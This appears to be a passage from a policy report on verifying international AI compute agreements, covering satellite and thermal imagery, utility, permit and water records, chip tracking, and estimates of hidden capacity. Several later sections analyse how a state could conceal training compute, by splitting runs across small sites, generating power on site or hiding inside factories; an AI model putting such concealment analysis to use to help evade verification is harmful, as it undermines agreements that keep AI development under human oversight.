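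On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", a possibility noted in the study. The company had also promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April of that year it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

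According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but 35 were visible there by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Opponents had discovered the 35 turbines by hiring an airplane to photograph the site. A verifier monitoring a foreign country may not be able to send a plane, but the study argues that a satellite could also have counted the turbines.

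The study also estimated the site's power supply. The local utility had published the capacity of two of its three substations. The third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred the same capacity, which matched a later statement from the utility. An estimate from the cooling equipment was less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for an expected 300 MW site.

These cases show that images can contradict an operator's account of construction, which happens outdoors over months. Images are less useful once a site is running, because little changes on the outside, and an image that shows every cooling fan does not show how fast the fans turn. Images taken during construction can give some information about the inside, since the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the operator plans to install. A verifier who expected to need these images later would have to buy them or find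 them in an archive, possibly before the site seemed important.

A study by the Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about discovery. It concludes that even very large data centers may be impossible to identify without already knowing their locations, because the buildings can look too generic. A large hall surrounded by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, for instance, but designs vary between companies and countries. In hot, dry places such as the Emirates, even the substation may be inside a building. High-resolution images can also cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, so searching an entire country would be expensive, though checking one site would not.

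### What thermal images add

Ordinary images show equipment, and thermal images might show whether it is working. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which increases with their temperature. Since a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, its coolers, transformers and perhaps its roof should be warmer when it is running.

The US government's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images of most of the world, but each pixel of the thermal sensor covers 100 by 100 meters, so the 100,000-square-meter Ajman site would fill about ten pixels. Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over a given place every 16 days, so together they can provide an image every eight days if the sky is clear.

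Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat 8 thermal images to examine one data center, QTS Atlanta 1. Their poster, published by HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, reports that the data center looked warmer than its surroundings in images from January to June 2022. They describe the work as exploratory. It did not compare the site with, for example, a large warehouse nearby, whose roof might also warm up in the sun. The result shows that a known data center can stand out in a Landsat image, but not that its computers caused the extra warmth.

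SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper thermal images than Landsat's. Their pixels are 3.5 meters wide, so about 800 would fit in one Landsat pixel, and an analyst can distinguish individual chillers and transformers. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and which parts of it are active. It also promises investors continuous monitoring "regardless of weather".

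SatVu gives little evidence for these promises. It illustrates them with one image of a data center, a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and does not report how often its readings were right. It published the post in January 2026, when it had no working satellite. According to Space.com's article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the Rockdale image probably dates from 2023, before SatVu's first satellite failed in December of that year. The second, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026. A single satellite in low orbit can see a given place for only minutes at a time, so it cannot monitor a data center continuously.

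The closest thing to an independent assessment of HotSat-2 is a paper on underwater sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that HotSat-2 measures infrared at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Satellites that accurately measure sea temperature compare two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air, which HotSat-2 cannot do. This matters less on land if the analyst only wants to know which of two chillers is warmer, but it is a problem when comparing images taken on different days.

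Thermal evidence might help show whether a finished data center is operating. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, another monitoring company, describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center campus that was due to start up in October 2025. Drone images from March 9, 2026 show the building finished, with all its rooftop cooling in place, but a thermal review found that it was not operating. An ordinary image would have suggested that it was ready. This is again a vendor's account of its own product, and a drone can get much closer to a building than a satellite can.

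### Weather, season and cooling design

SatVu's promise about the weather conflicts with how thermal infrared works. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature Gap-Free* (2026) explains that clouds absorb the radiation from the ground and emit their own at a lower temperature. A satellite above a thick cloud therefore measures the top of the cloud. Thin clouds are more misleading because they let part of the signal through and make the ground seem cooler than it is. Cloud shadows also briefly cool the ground. A running data center could look idle on a cloudy day, so a verifier would need several clear images, which could take months to collect in a cloudy region.

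Season and time of day affect the contrast between a site and its surroundings. *FusionNet* (2025) used Landsat's thermal bands to identify cement plants and found that their signal stayed consistent in April while the land around them began to warm. A cement kiln is far hotter than anything in a data center, where even warm cooling water is only about 45 °C. Sunlit asphalt can get hotter than that on a summer afternoon, and SatVu's first images showed heat spreading from parking lots in Las Vegas. Data centers should be easiest to distinguish in images taken at night, preferably in cold weather.

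How warm a data center appears in a thermal satellite image depends as much on its cooling system as on the weather. In an evaporative tower, most of the heat leaves as water vapor, so the tower can remove a lot of heat without getting very warm. Dry coolers have warmer surfaces, but they transfer their heat to air, which barely shows up in a thermal image. A surface 10 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates only about 60 watts more per square meter. Even a full hectare would radiate only an extra 0.6 MW, less than 1% of the heat from a 100 MW site. Thermal images are therefore better for detecting warm equipment than for measuring a site's power use. They could help confirm a shutdown, but a site with a few racks still running might look much the same as one that was off.

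Water can hide a data center's heat from satellites almost completely. Teague and colleagues calculated how much a 150 to 200 MW data center on the seabed, about 35 meters down, would warm the surface. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat and the surface would warm by less than 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface would warm by about 0.7 °C, or up to 2.4 °C in summer, when warm and cold layers mix less. Satellites have tracked warm water for up to 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface.

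Hiding the heat underwater is difficult because large training runs need frequent repairs, which are very hard to make there, and only a few dozen ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think ordinary satellite images of construction or maintenance would be more likely to reveal such a project than thermal images of it in operation. They think a disguised industrial building or an underground site would be an easier way to evade an agreement.

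### Telling an AI site from a bitcoin mine or a factory

The Rockdale image also shows that thermal evidence cannot identify what a facility is computing. Rockdale has a 700 MW bitcoin mine, where specialized computers perform the repetitive calculations that secure the currency. Like an AI data center, a mine runs day and night and turns nearly all its electricity into heat. SatVu could use the image to advertise data center monitoring because the chillers, transformers and electrical yards of the two kinds of facility look similar from above.

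There are enough cryptocurrency mines to cause confusion with AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also use large amounts of power around the clock. Factories are easier to rule out than mines because an analyst can look for evidence of what they make. *FusionNet*, for example, combined the thermal bands with shortwave infrared, which helps distinguish a cement plant from other land because it is sensitive to minerals and moisture.

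At Horinger, the density of cooling equipment distinguished probable AI buildings from ordinary data centers, but it would not distinguish them from bitcoin mines, which are also full of power-hungry chips. Backup generators are a better clue, because mines need them less. A mine loses some income when the power fails, but it can restart without losing earlier work. Rows of diesel generators therefore suggest a data center, though their absence is only weak evidence of a mine, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load. An operator who left out generators to make an AI site look like a mine would have to accept interruptions whenever the power failed.

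A verifier could establish from outside that a site has hundreds of megawatts of cooling and is probably running, and still not know whether an agreement on AI applies to it, because the site could be a bitcoin mine. Inspectors could settle this inside the building, since the chips in a bitcoin mine can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI.

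## Electricity, permit and water records as evidence

Satellite images can show a site's equipment but not its owner's name or electricity bill, which local offices often have on record. An operator who wants 100 MW from the grid has to ask a utility for it, and one who installs diesel generators or gas turbines normally needs a permit from an environmental agency. A verifier would be reusing records that utilities and agencies keep to plan power lines, divide costs and limit pollution.

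### Who holds which records

The records usually begin with an interconnection request, in which a developer tells the utility how much power it wants, where and by when. The utility and the regional grid operator keep the request, which may be years older than the building. It can therefore give early warning of a new data center, but many requests lead to nothing. Developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places, and *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes the special tariffs and other measures now taking shape to weed them out. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has pointed out the value of continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wants to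 charge the right customers for new power plants, but a verifier would need the same information to know which requests had become running sites.

Orders for transformers, substations and transmission lines are better evidence, because somebody has to pay for the equipment. Utilities keep records of these orders, and state regulators often hold the applications for new lines. These documents show the most power a site could draw from the grid, but some of that capacity may be meant for future growth or for other customers.

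Once the site is running, the utility's meter records how much electricity it draws from the grid, typically at least once an hour for a customer of this size. These readings are the most useful records and the hardest for outsiders to get. Companies treat their energy data as proprietary, according to a WIRED article, *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. The meter doesn't record electricity that the site generates for itself.

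Air permits partly fill that gap. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute, so a state or local agency normally has to approve them, and many agencies post the documents online. Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a site has and the capacity of each. The applications may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, including those on land not yet cleared. A tax abatement agreement provided further information about Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas.

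Estimating IT power from a generator permit takes some guesswork. Suppose a permit lists 100 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, or 250 MW in total. If the operator sized them to carry the whole site at a PUE of 1.2, the IT power would be about 208 MW. The true figure would be lower if some of the generators are spares. If the operator plans to pause training during a power failure, the site could be several times larger than its backup power suggests. Permits also describe plans, which change, whereas a recent image shows what the operator has built.

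### What disclosure rules require

The United States has no comprehensive measurement of how much electricity its data centers use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, runs ten electricity surveys, but it sends them to companies that produce, deliver and sell power, not to the customers who use it (EIA, 2025). National totals for data centers therefore come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much electricity computing equipment should use, based on shipments of that equipment. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) had details of 403 individual sites for *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, but they still had to estimate the sites' electricity consumption.

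Modeled estimates of total data center electricity use are too imprecise to reveal a single hidden site. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A hidden site drawing 100 MW all year would use 0.9 terawatt-hours, or 0.5 percent of that total.

In March 2026, EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking 196 companies about at least one data center each (EIA, 2026). The agency's administrator told senators in April that the pilots were a step toward a mandatory national survey and would cover on-site generation, according to the letter from EIA. On November 27, the agency proposed that survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. About 1,400 respondents would file once a year,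 starting in 2027 with figures for the year before, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The proposal does not specify whether filing would be mandatory.

Even a mandatory survey would do little to help a verifier. EIA would publish only totals, because a 2018 law protects confidential statistics and generally bars agencies from using an identifiable company's answers for enforcement. An inspector could not look up a particular site unless the company agreed or Congress changed the law. The survey would also be slow, since a data center that opened in January 2027 would first appear in the figures collected in 2028.

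Other American measures put the duty on utilities. Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 1, 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). It would require utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a registry of loads of 50 MW or more for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and about similar requests elsewhere in the state. That helps with the duplicate requests, but the information goes to the utility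 and not to the public.

Since 2024, the European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year on their electricity, water, reused heat and data traffic, among other things. The public database shows totals for each country, not individual sites. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so a military AI project would not be covered.

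| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of IT power | Data centers | In force, first reports in 2024 |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | Data centers | Proposed, comments open until January 26, 2027 |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | Utilities | Approved by the federal regulator |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | New large customers | Law since 2025 |
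| BAAJA sales reporting | Electricity sold to data centers | Utilities | Approved by Congress |

These thresholds suit grid planning but are far too high for some of the proposed AI agreements. A site drawing 49 MW would stay out of the PJM registry. At a PUE of 1.2 and 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, it could hold about 49,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, those chips would take less than six hours to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that MIRI's draft treaty prohibits. A site just below EIA's 1 MW threshold would need about ten days.

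Some of these records may also become scarcer. Kircher and Cha (2026), who oppose the act, argue in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that it would remove opportunities for communities to comment on where data centers go and make it easier for the government to exempt sites from environmental rules. They are concerned about pollution and electricity bills, but public and environmental reviews also produce documents that outsiders use to identify sites. Heatmap lists seven states at various stages of enacting laws that would have data centers bring their own power supply, which could leave less of their electricity use metered by utilities. Secrecy agreements between developers and local officials are another obstacle. H.R. 8033, a House bill introduced in March 2026, would ban some of them, according to congress.wiki.

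### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, outsiders could compare permits, aerial photographs and public statements about the same equipment. Opponents photographed the 35 gas turbines there in the spring of 2025. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 were running, the number in the company's permit application, and that the others were in storage. Ordinary photographs could not show whether he was right, because a stored turbine looks much like a running one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group working with local opponents, then published aerial thermal images in which 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

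The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines that July, about a year after xAI had begun using turbines at the site, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. A search for issued permits during that year would have found none for the turbines, even though they were supplying one of the largest AI data centers in the world. The absence of a permit is therefore weak evidence that a site has no generators.

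xAI installed turbines for its next site, Colossus 2, across the state line in Mississippi, where a search of Tennessee's records would have missed them. Epoch AI's researchers say in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that xAI did this "possibly to get faster approval". In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI, alleging that it ran turbines in Mississippi without a permit, according to the WIRED article.

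Epoch AI's researchers used images and company statements to judge how much of Colossus 2 was running. In the images, the battery facility looked complete, the turbines looked connected, and there was little construction around them. The researchers concluded from this and from earlier posts by Elon Musk, who heads the company, that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operational. The images support the conclusion that the site had power, but they cannot show the number of chips, so that figure relies on Musk's posts.

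A verifier could still check whether that number was plausible. At about 2.1 kW per chip, including the rest of the IT equipment, 110,000 chips need roughly 230 MW. If the permits and the grid connection together had allowed only 100 MW, the chips could not all have been running at full power. A total of 400 MW would have made the claim possible without proving it.

The Memphis case shows how several incomplete records can expose a discrepancy in a country where people may fly over a site, publish the photographs and sue. It is weaker evidence about countries where people can't do these things. Also, xAI was only disputing which rules applied to its turbines, not hiding the data center.

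### Water use

Evaporating a kilogram of water at the temperatures in a cooling tower absorbs about 2.45 megajoules of heat. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so removing 1 MW of heat for a day by evaporation alone takes

$$\frac{1\ \text{MJ/s} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s}}{2.45\ \text{MJ/kg}} \approx 35{,}000\ \text{kg} = 35\ \text{cubic meters}$$

A site that releases 100 MW of heat through evaporation loses about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day. It takes in more than that because the operator also drains the cooling towers regularly. If the operator lets minerals build up to four times their original concentration, the towers take in about 4,700 cubic meters a day and drain about 1,200.

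The intake appears on the water supplier's meter, and the drained water may appear in a discharge permit or a sewer bill. A verifier with both figures could subtract one from the other and divide by 35:

$$\text{heat removed by evaporation, in MW} \approx \frac{\text{intake} - \text{discharge}}{35}$$

Here the difference is 3,500 cubic meters a day, which gives 100 MW. The estimate includes heat from electricity that the site generated itself, but leaves out any heat that warmed the air. It would be too high if some of the water went to lawns or leaked from pipes. An operator who pumps water from a private well might not appear in the supplier's records.

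Annual water figures can make a site look much smaller than it is. Suppose a 100 MW site uses dry coolers for most of the year and evaporation only on the 30 hottest days. Its water use would average about 290 cubic meters a day over the year, roughly the same as an 8 MW site that used evaporation every day. Monthly figures would show the peak, and a peak in hot weather would also help distinguish cooling from a factory process that uses water all year.

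Evaporative cooling consumes water, but dry-cooled data centers may use almost none, so low water use is not evidence that a site isn't computing. The Congressional Research Service compares the water use of a 100 MW American data center to that of about 2,600 households, but this figure is an average over types of cooling, and any particular site could be far above or below it.

High water use is weak evidence that a site is a data center. Paper mills and power plants also evaporate large amounts, and 70 hectares of crops need roughly 3,500 cubic meters on a summer day. Water records are more useful once a verifier knows that a site is a data center. If an operator declared 20 MW but the site evaporated 3,500 cubic meters a day, enough to remove about 100 MW of heat, the operator would have to explain the other 80 MW.

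### One hidden site among a thousand loads

Finding an unknown site from records is harder because almost all large electricity users are not AI data centers. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial loads, one of which is a hidden AI data center. A verifier has electricity records for all of them and a test for suspicious patterns, such as loads that stay high day and night at companies with no obvious product. The test flags 95% of AI data centers and 5% of other loads. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the error rates of such a test.

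The test would wrongly flag about 50 of the 999 ordinary loads, and there is a 95% chance that it would also flag the AI site. The probability that any one flagged load is the right one is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 1.9\%$$

A test that is 95% accurate therefore produces about 50 false leads for each real one. Catching every AI site would barely help, because the chance that a flagged site is an AI site would still be only 2%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would help much more, leaving about ten false leads for each real one.

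Commercial satellite images would be a good way to shorten the list, because they are a different kind of evidence and an analyst would need them for only about 51 places instead of 1,000. Epoch AI rules out warehouses and factories partly by looking for outdoor cooling, generators and a substation together. If this check also caught 95% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, two or three false leads would remain, and the probability that a flagged site is an AI site would rise to about 27%.

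That calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which would not be true for Bitcoin mines. If the country had ten mines, most of them might pass both tests. Customs records of chip imports, or a visit, would then be more useful than checking the power data again. Water records would be a poor way to eliminate sites, because a verifier might rule out a dry-cooled data center.

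### Records with and without a country's consent

A cooperative government could give a verifier the full list of large electricity customers, along with their meter readings and permits. The verifier could visit a sample of these customers, test the meters and compare the records with one another. It could also ask for records from before the agreement, when operators had less reason to falsify them.

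In principle, the verifier could check the list itself by comparing the electricity that enters a region's grid with the total on customers' meters. The two always differ because power lines and transformers lose around 5% of the electricity. In a region that uses 10,000 MW, normal losses would be about 500 MW, and an unlisted 100 MW data center would raise the apparent losses to about 600 MW. A careful grid engineer might notice that increase, but an outsider with rough national statistics would not.

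If a country does not consent to verification, the verifier has only what that country publishes and what the verifier's own intelligence services can obtain, such as stolen grid data. Many of the public records that help researchers in the United States may not exist elsewhere. Even within the United States, Epoch AI finds that local governments differ in what they put online, and its researchers cannot forecast a site's development as far ahead without the site's permits.

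A private company that hides a data center has to deceive the utility and the permitting office, but a government may control both and could exempt the site from permits or list it as a steel mill. To be convincing, the false listing has to match what grid operators see and the supposed mill's purchases and sales, so more people have to know that something is wrong, and any of them could report it. Putting the data center inside a power plant would keep it off the utility's customer list, but the plant would burn more fuel than it needs to produce the electricity it delivers.

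Stolen records are also harder to use than public ones such as published permits, which anyone can check. A state that accuses another of a violation may be unable to show stolen billing data without revealing how it got them, and other governments would then have to take its word for what the records contain.

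## How much computing could stay undetected

Whether a state could hide a data center depends mainly on its size. Epoch AI argues that gigawatt projects are hard to hide because they need massive chillers and involve thousands of people. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret data centers to be too easy to build, and would rather track AI chips from the factory onward. The two positions mostly concern sites of different sizes.

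### Which sizes the dispute is about

A site with a gigawatt of IT power can run the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s if it uses Nvidia's B200 chips. Scher and Thiergart worry about much smaller sites. They concede that searching for data centers may work if an agreement covers only those with more than 50,000 AI chips, which would draw about 65 MW if the chips were H100s. Epoch AI's argument therefore concerns sites with about 15 times as much power as the smallest ones Scher and Thiergart think a search might find.

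Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be harder to detect because it could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket.

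How much this matters depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach those limits if every chip ran at the full speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Real training would take at least twice as long.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
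|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A commercial building with chillers | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Too much cooling for the size of the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A large industrial site | 3 hours | 4 months |

With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, a violator in a hurry needs close to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's argument about cooling equipment is strong. An ordinary-looking building is enough to violate MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, so satellites would be of little use.

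Some disagreement remains about large sites. Scher and Thiergart consider searching for data centers less robust than tracking chips, even for sites with more than 50,000 chips. They assume that the violator is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, whereas most of the sites in Epoch AI's database belong to companies that announced them. A state has to remove the same heat as a company, so the argument about chillers applies to both. But that argument only shows that a large site is hard to keep out of sight, and a state could try to disguise it as another kind of facility.

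A large data center is also harder to hide in a country with a smaller power supply. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centers would equal about 90% of the United Kingdom's power generation capacity, 50% of France's and 25% of Japan's. A one-gigawatt site would therefore take about 3% of British capacity, which grid engineers could hardly overlook. The same site would take a much smaller share in China or the United States.

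### Tracking the chips instead

The case for tracking chips rests on how few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data center. This would work equally well for chips in a gigawatt campus or a shipping container. If no new chips could escape registration and tracking, the verifier would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

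That initial search is the difficult part, because millions of AI chips are already in circulation and nobody has kept a central register of them. Scher and Thiergart expect missing chips to be hard to find, since from a distance they look like other computer equipment. Chips that securely report their own location would help, but in 2025 Scher and Thiergart thought these were at least two years away. Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centers and check serial numbers.

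American export controls offer some evidence of how chip tracking can fail. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undiscovered smuggling.

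C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Trade records of this kind therefore captured only a tiny part of the flow that Epoch AI estimates.

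An agreement could track chips better than export controls, which one government imposes while the buyers' government has no reason to help. Under a treaty, China would agree to register its chips, and inspectors could compare factory records with what they found in data centers. Smuggling is also not proof of hidden sites, because a smuggled chip may sit in a well-known data center whose owner hides only where it came from. But smuggled chips would be missing from an honest register, and a state that planned to cheat could leave them out of its declaration.

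A violator needs chips that nobody is tracking and a place to run them unnoticed. Searching for sites could expose a large project even if the chip register were incomplete, while tracking chips would limit how many small sites a violator could fill. Because smaller sites are much harder to find, an agreement with a low limit on computing would have to rely mainly on tracking chips.

### Estimates of hidden capacity

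Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

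The figure of one million is a judgment about how much tracing would achieve, not a count. It probably overstates how many chips are hidden now, because thousands of ordinary businesses and universities own a few chips each. It may be too low as a limit on what a state could hide in the future, because a government could take chips from a company whose ownership of them is well documented and falsely report them as scrapped or exported.

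Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a single concealed data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They caution that concealment is the least studied part of their analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public researchers cannot.

Another approach is to add up the computing power that a country's known AI services need and compare the total with its supply of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the need for China but doesn't make the comparison. It allots 45,000 H100-equivalents to government surveillance, military-adjacent uses and industrial systems together. The author is least confident in this number because military AI leaves almost no public trace. A secret project would fall into this same category.

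The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI. In its *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group also modeled how much computing China could secretly keep out of such a deal. It estimated between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with 80% confidence, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's post on open research questions. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

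The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both countries act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the estimated range is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000.

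These figures describe how many chips China could divert, without accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The group behind the scenario thinks a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, though it is less sure without new technology such as reliable lie detectors. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and consider the estimate highly uncertain. The estimate is a structured judgment because no one has data on AI projects that stayed secret.

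Even one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, so a state might prefer several sites to a single huge one. A project of the median size would fill 15 sites of that size. Its chance of staying undetected would depend partly on whether splitting the work makes discovery less likely.

### Splitting the work among smaller sites

A smaller site is harder to find, but a project with more sites has more chances of being found. If each of *n* sites has a probability *p* of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that a verifier finds at least one is

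$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a state divides 100,000 H100-equivalents among ten sites, each with a 20% chance of discovery. The verifier would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the state used 100 sites with a 2% chance each, the probability would still be 87%. It would fall to 18% if each of the 100 sites had a 0.2% chance. These percentages are illustrative, but splitting protects a project only if the risk per site falls faster than the number of sites rises. The calculation also assumes that the sites are independent, whereas one informant could expose many sites that share suppliers or staff.

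The other cost is communication. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different data and then combine their corrections to the model after every step. Scher and Thiergart calculate that for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each group of 128 H100s would have to send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Moving data that fast is easy inside a data center but very expensive between cities.

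Sites can reduce this traffic by training separately for many steps before combining results, and by compressing what they send. In a 2024 experiment with the DiLoCo method, a model with 150 million parameters trained about as well as it did with normal training when sites exchanged results only once every 500 steps. In a later experiment, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with normal training when sites exchanged results every 125 steps, and worse again at 500. Compression has reduced the data sent by a factor of 117 without harming results, though only when adjusting an existing model.

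Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces the required bandwidth a hundredfold, and they multiply the reductions. This lowers the requirement for Llama 3.1 from 131 gigabytes per second to about 13 megabytes per second, which a good home internet connection can provide. They call this adjustment rough, since reductions measured separately on small models might not combine fully on a large one.

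Developers have since trained much larger models this way. In 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using computers that worked together over the internet. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

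This is about half the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, almost 50 times the level at which it would require inspectors' approval, and about 1/2,000 of 10<sup>27</sup>. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, describes training it on several large groups of chips in multiple data centers. But Google did this openly, in big data centers linked by its own network, so Gemini 2.5 is not evidence that a developer could train a leading model across many small, hidden sites.

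Splitting a training run between sites is already a practical way to evade an agreement with a low limit, but it is unproven against a high one. Each site must also be large enough to hold the whole model on its chips, unless the developer divides the model between sites and accepts further delays.

### Generating power on site

A site with its own power plant can be absent from utility records. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. They conclude that a state may be able to generate substantial power secretly.

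Generating power on site is a better way to avoid an electricity meter than to avoid satellites, because the power plant creates other evidence. A gas-fired plant that is 40% efficient burns 250 MW of fuel to supply 100 MW of electricity. All of that energy eventually leaves the site as heat, so the site releases two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power. The plant also needs a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. A reactor needs little fuel, but it requires specialized staff and, in many countries, is visited by nuclear inspectors.

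### Hiding inside another industry

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest disguise for a data center. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, and workers can come and go without raising suspicion. If the site replaces a factory that used as much electricity, demand on the grid may change little.

If a state hides computers in a factory and runs them on the factory's power, the factory produces less. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that gave up 100 MW would produce roughly 60,000 tons less per year. Its owners would have to explain the shortfall to customers or falsify the accounts. The building would also need cooling equipment that a smelter does not have. The state could avoid the drop in production by building extra power supply for the computers, but then it would have to explain the extra power.

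Hiding computing within an industrial site's power use is most useful at moderate sizes. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is a small part of a large smelter's consumption, and an inspector could plausibly attribute it to a new furnace or a measurement error.

### Going underground or into orbit

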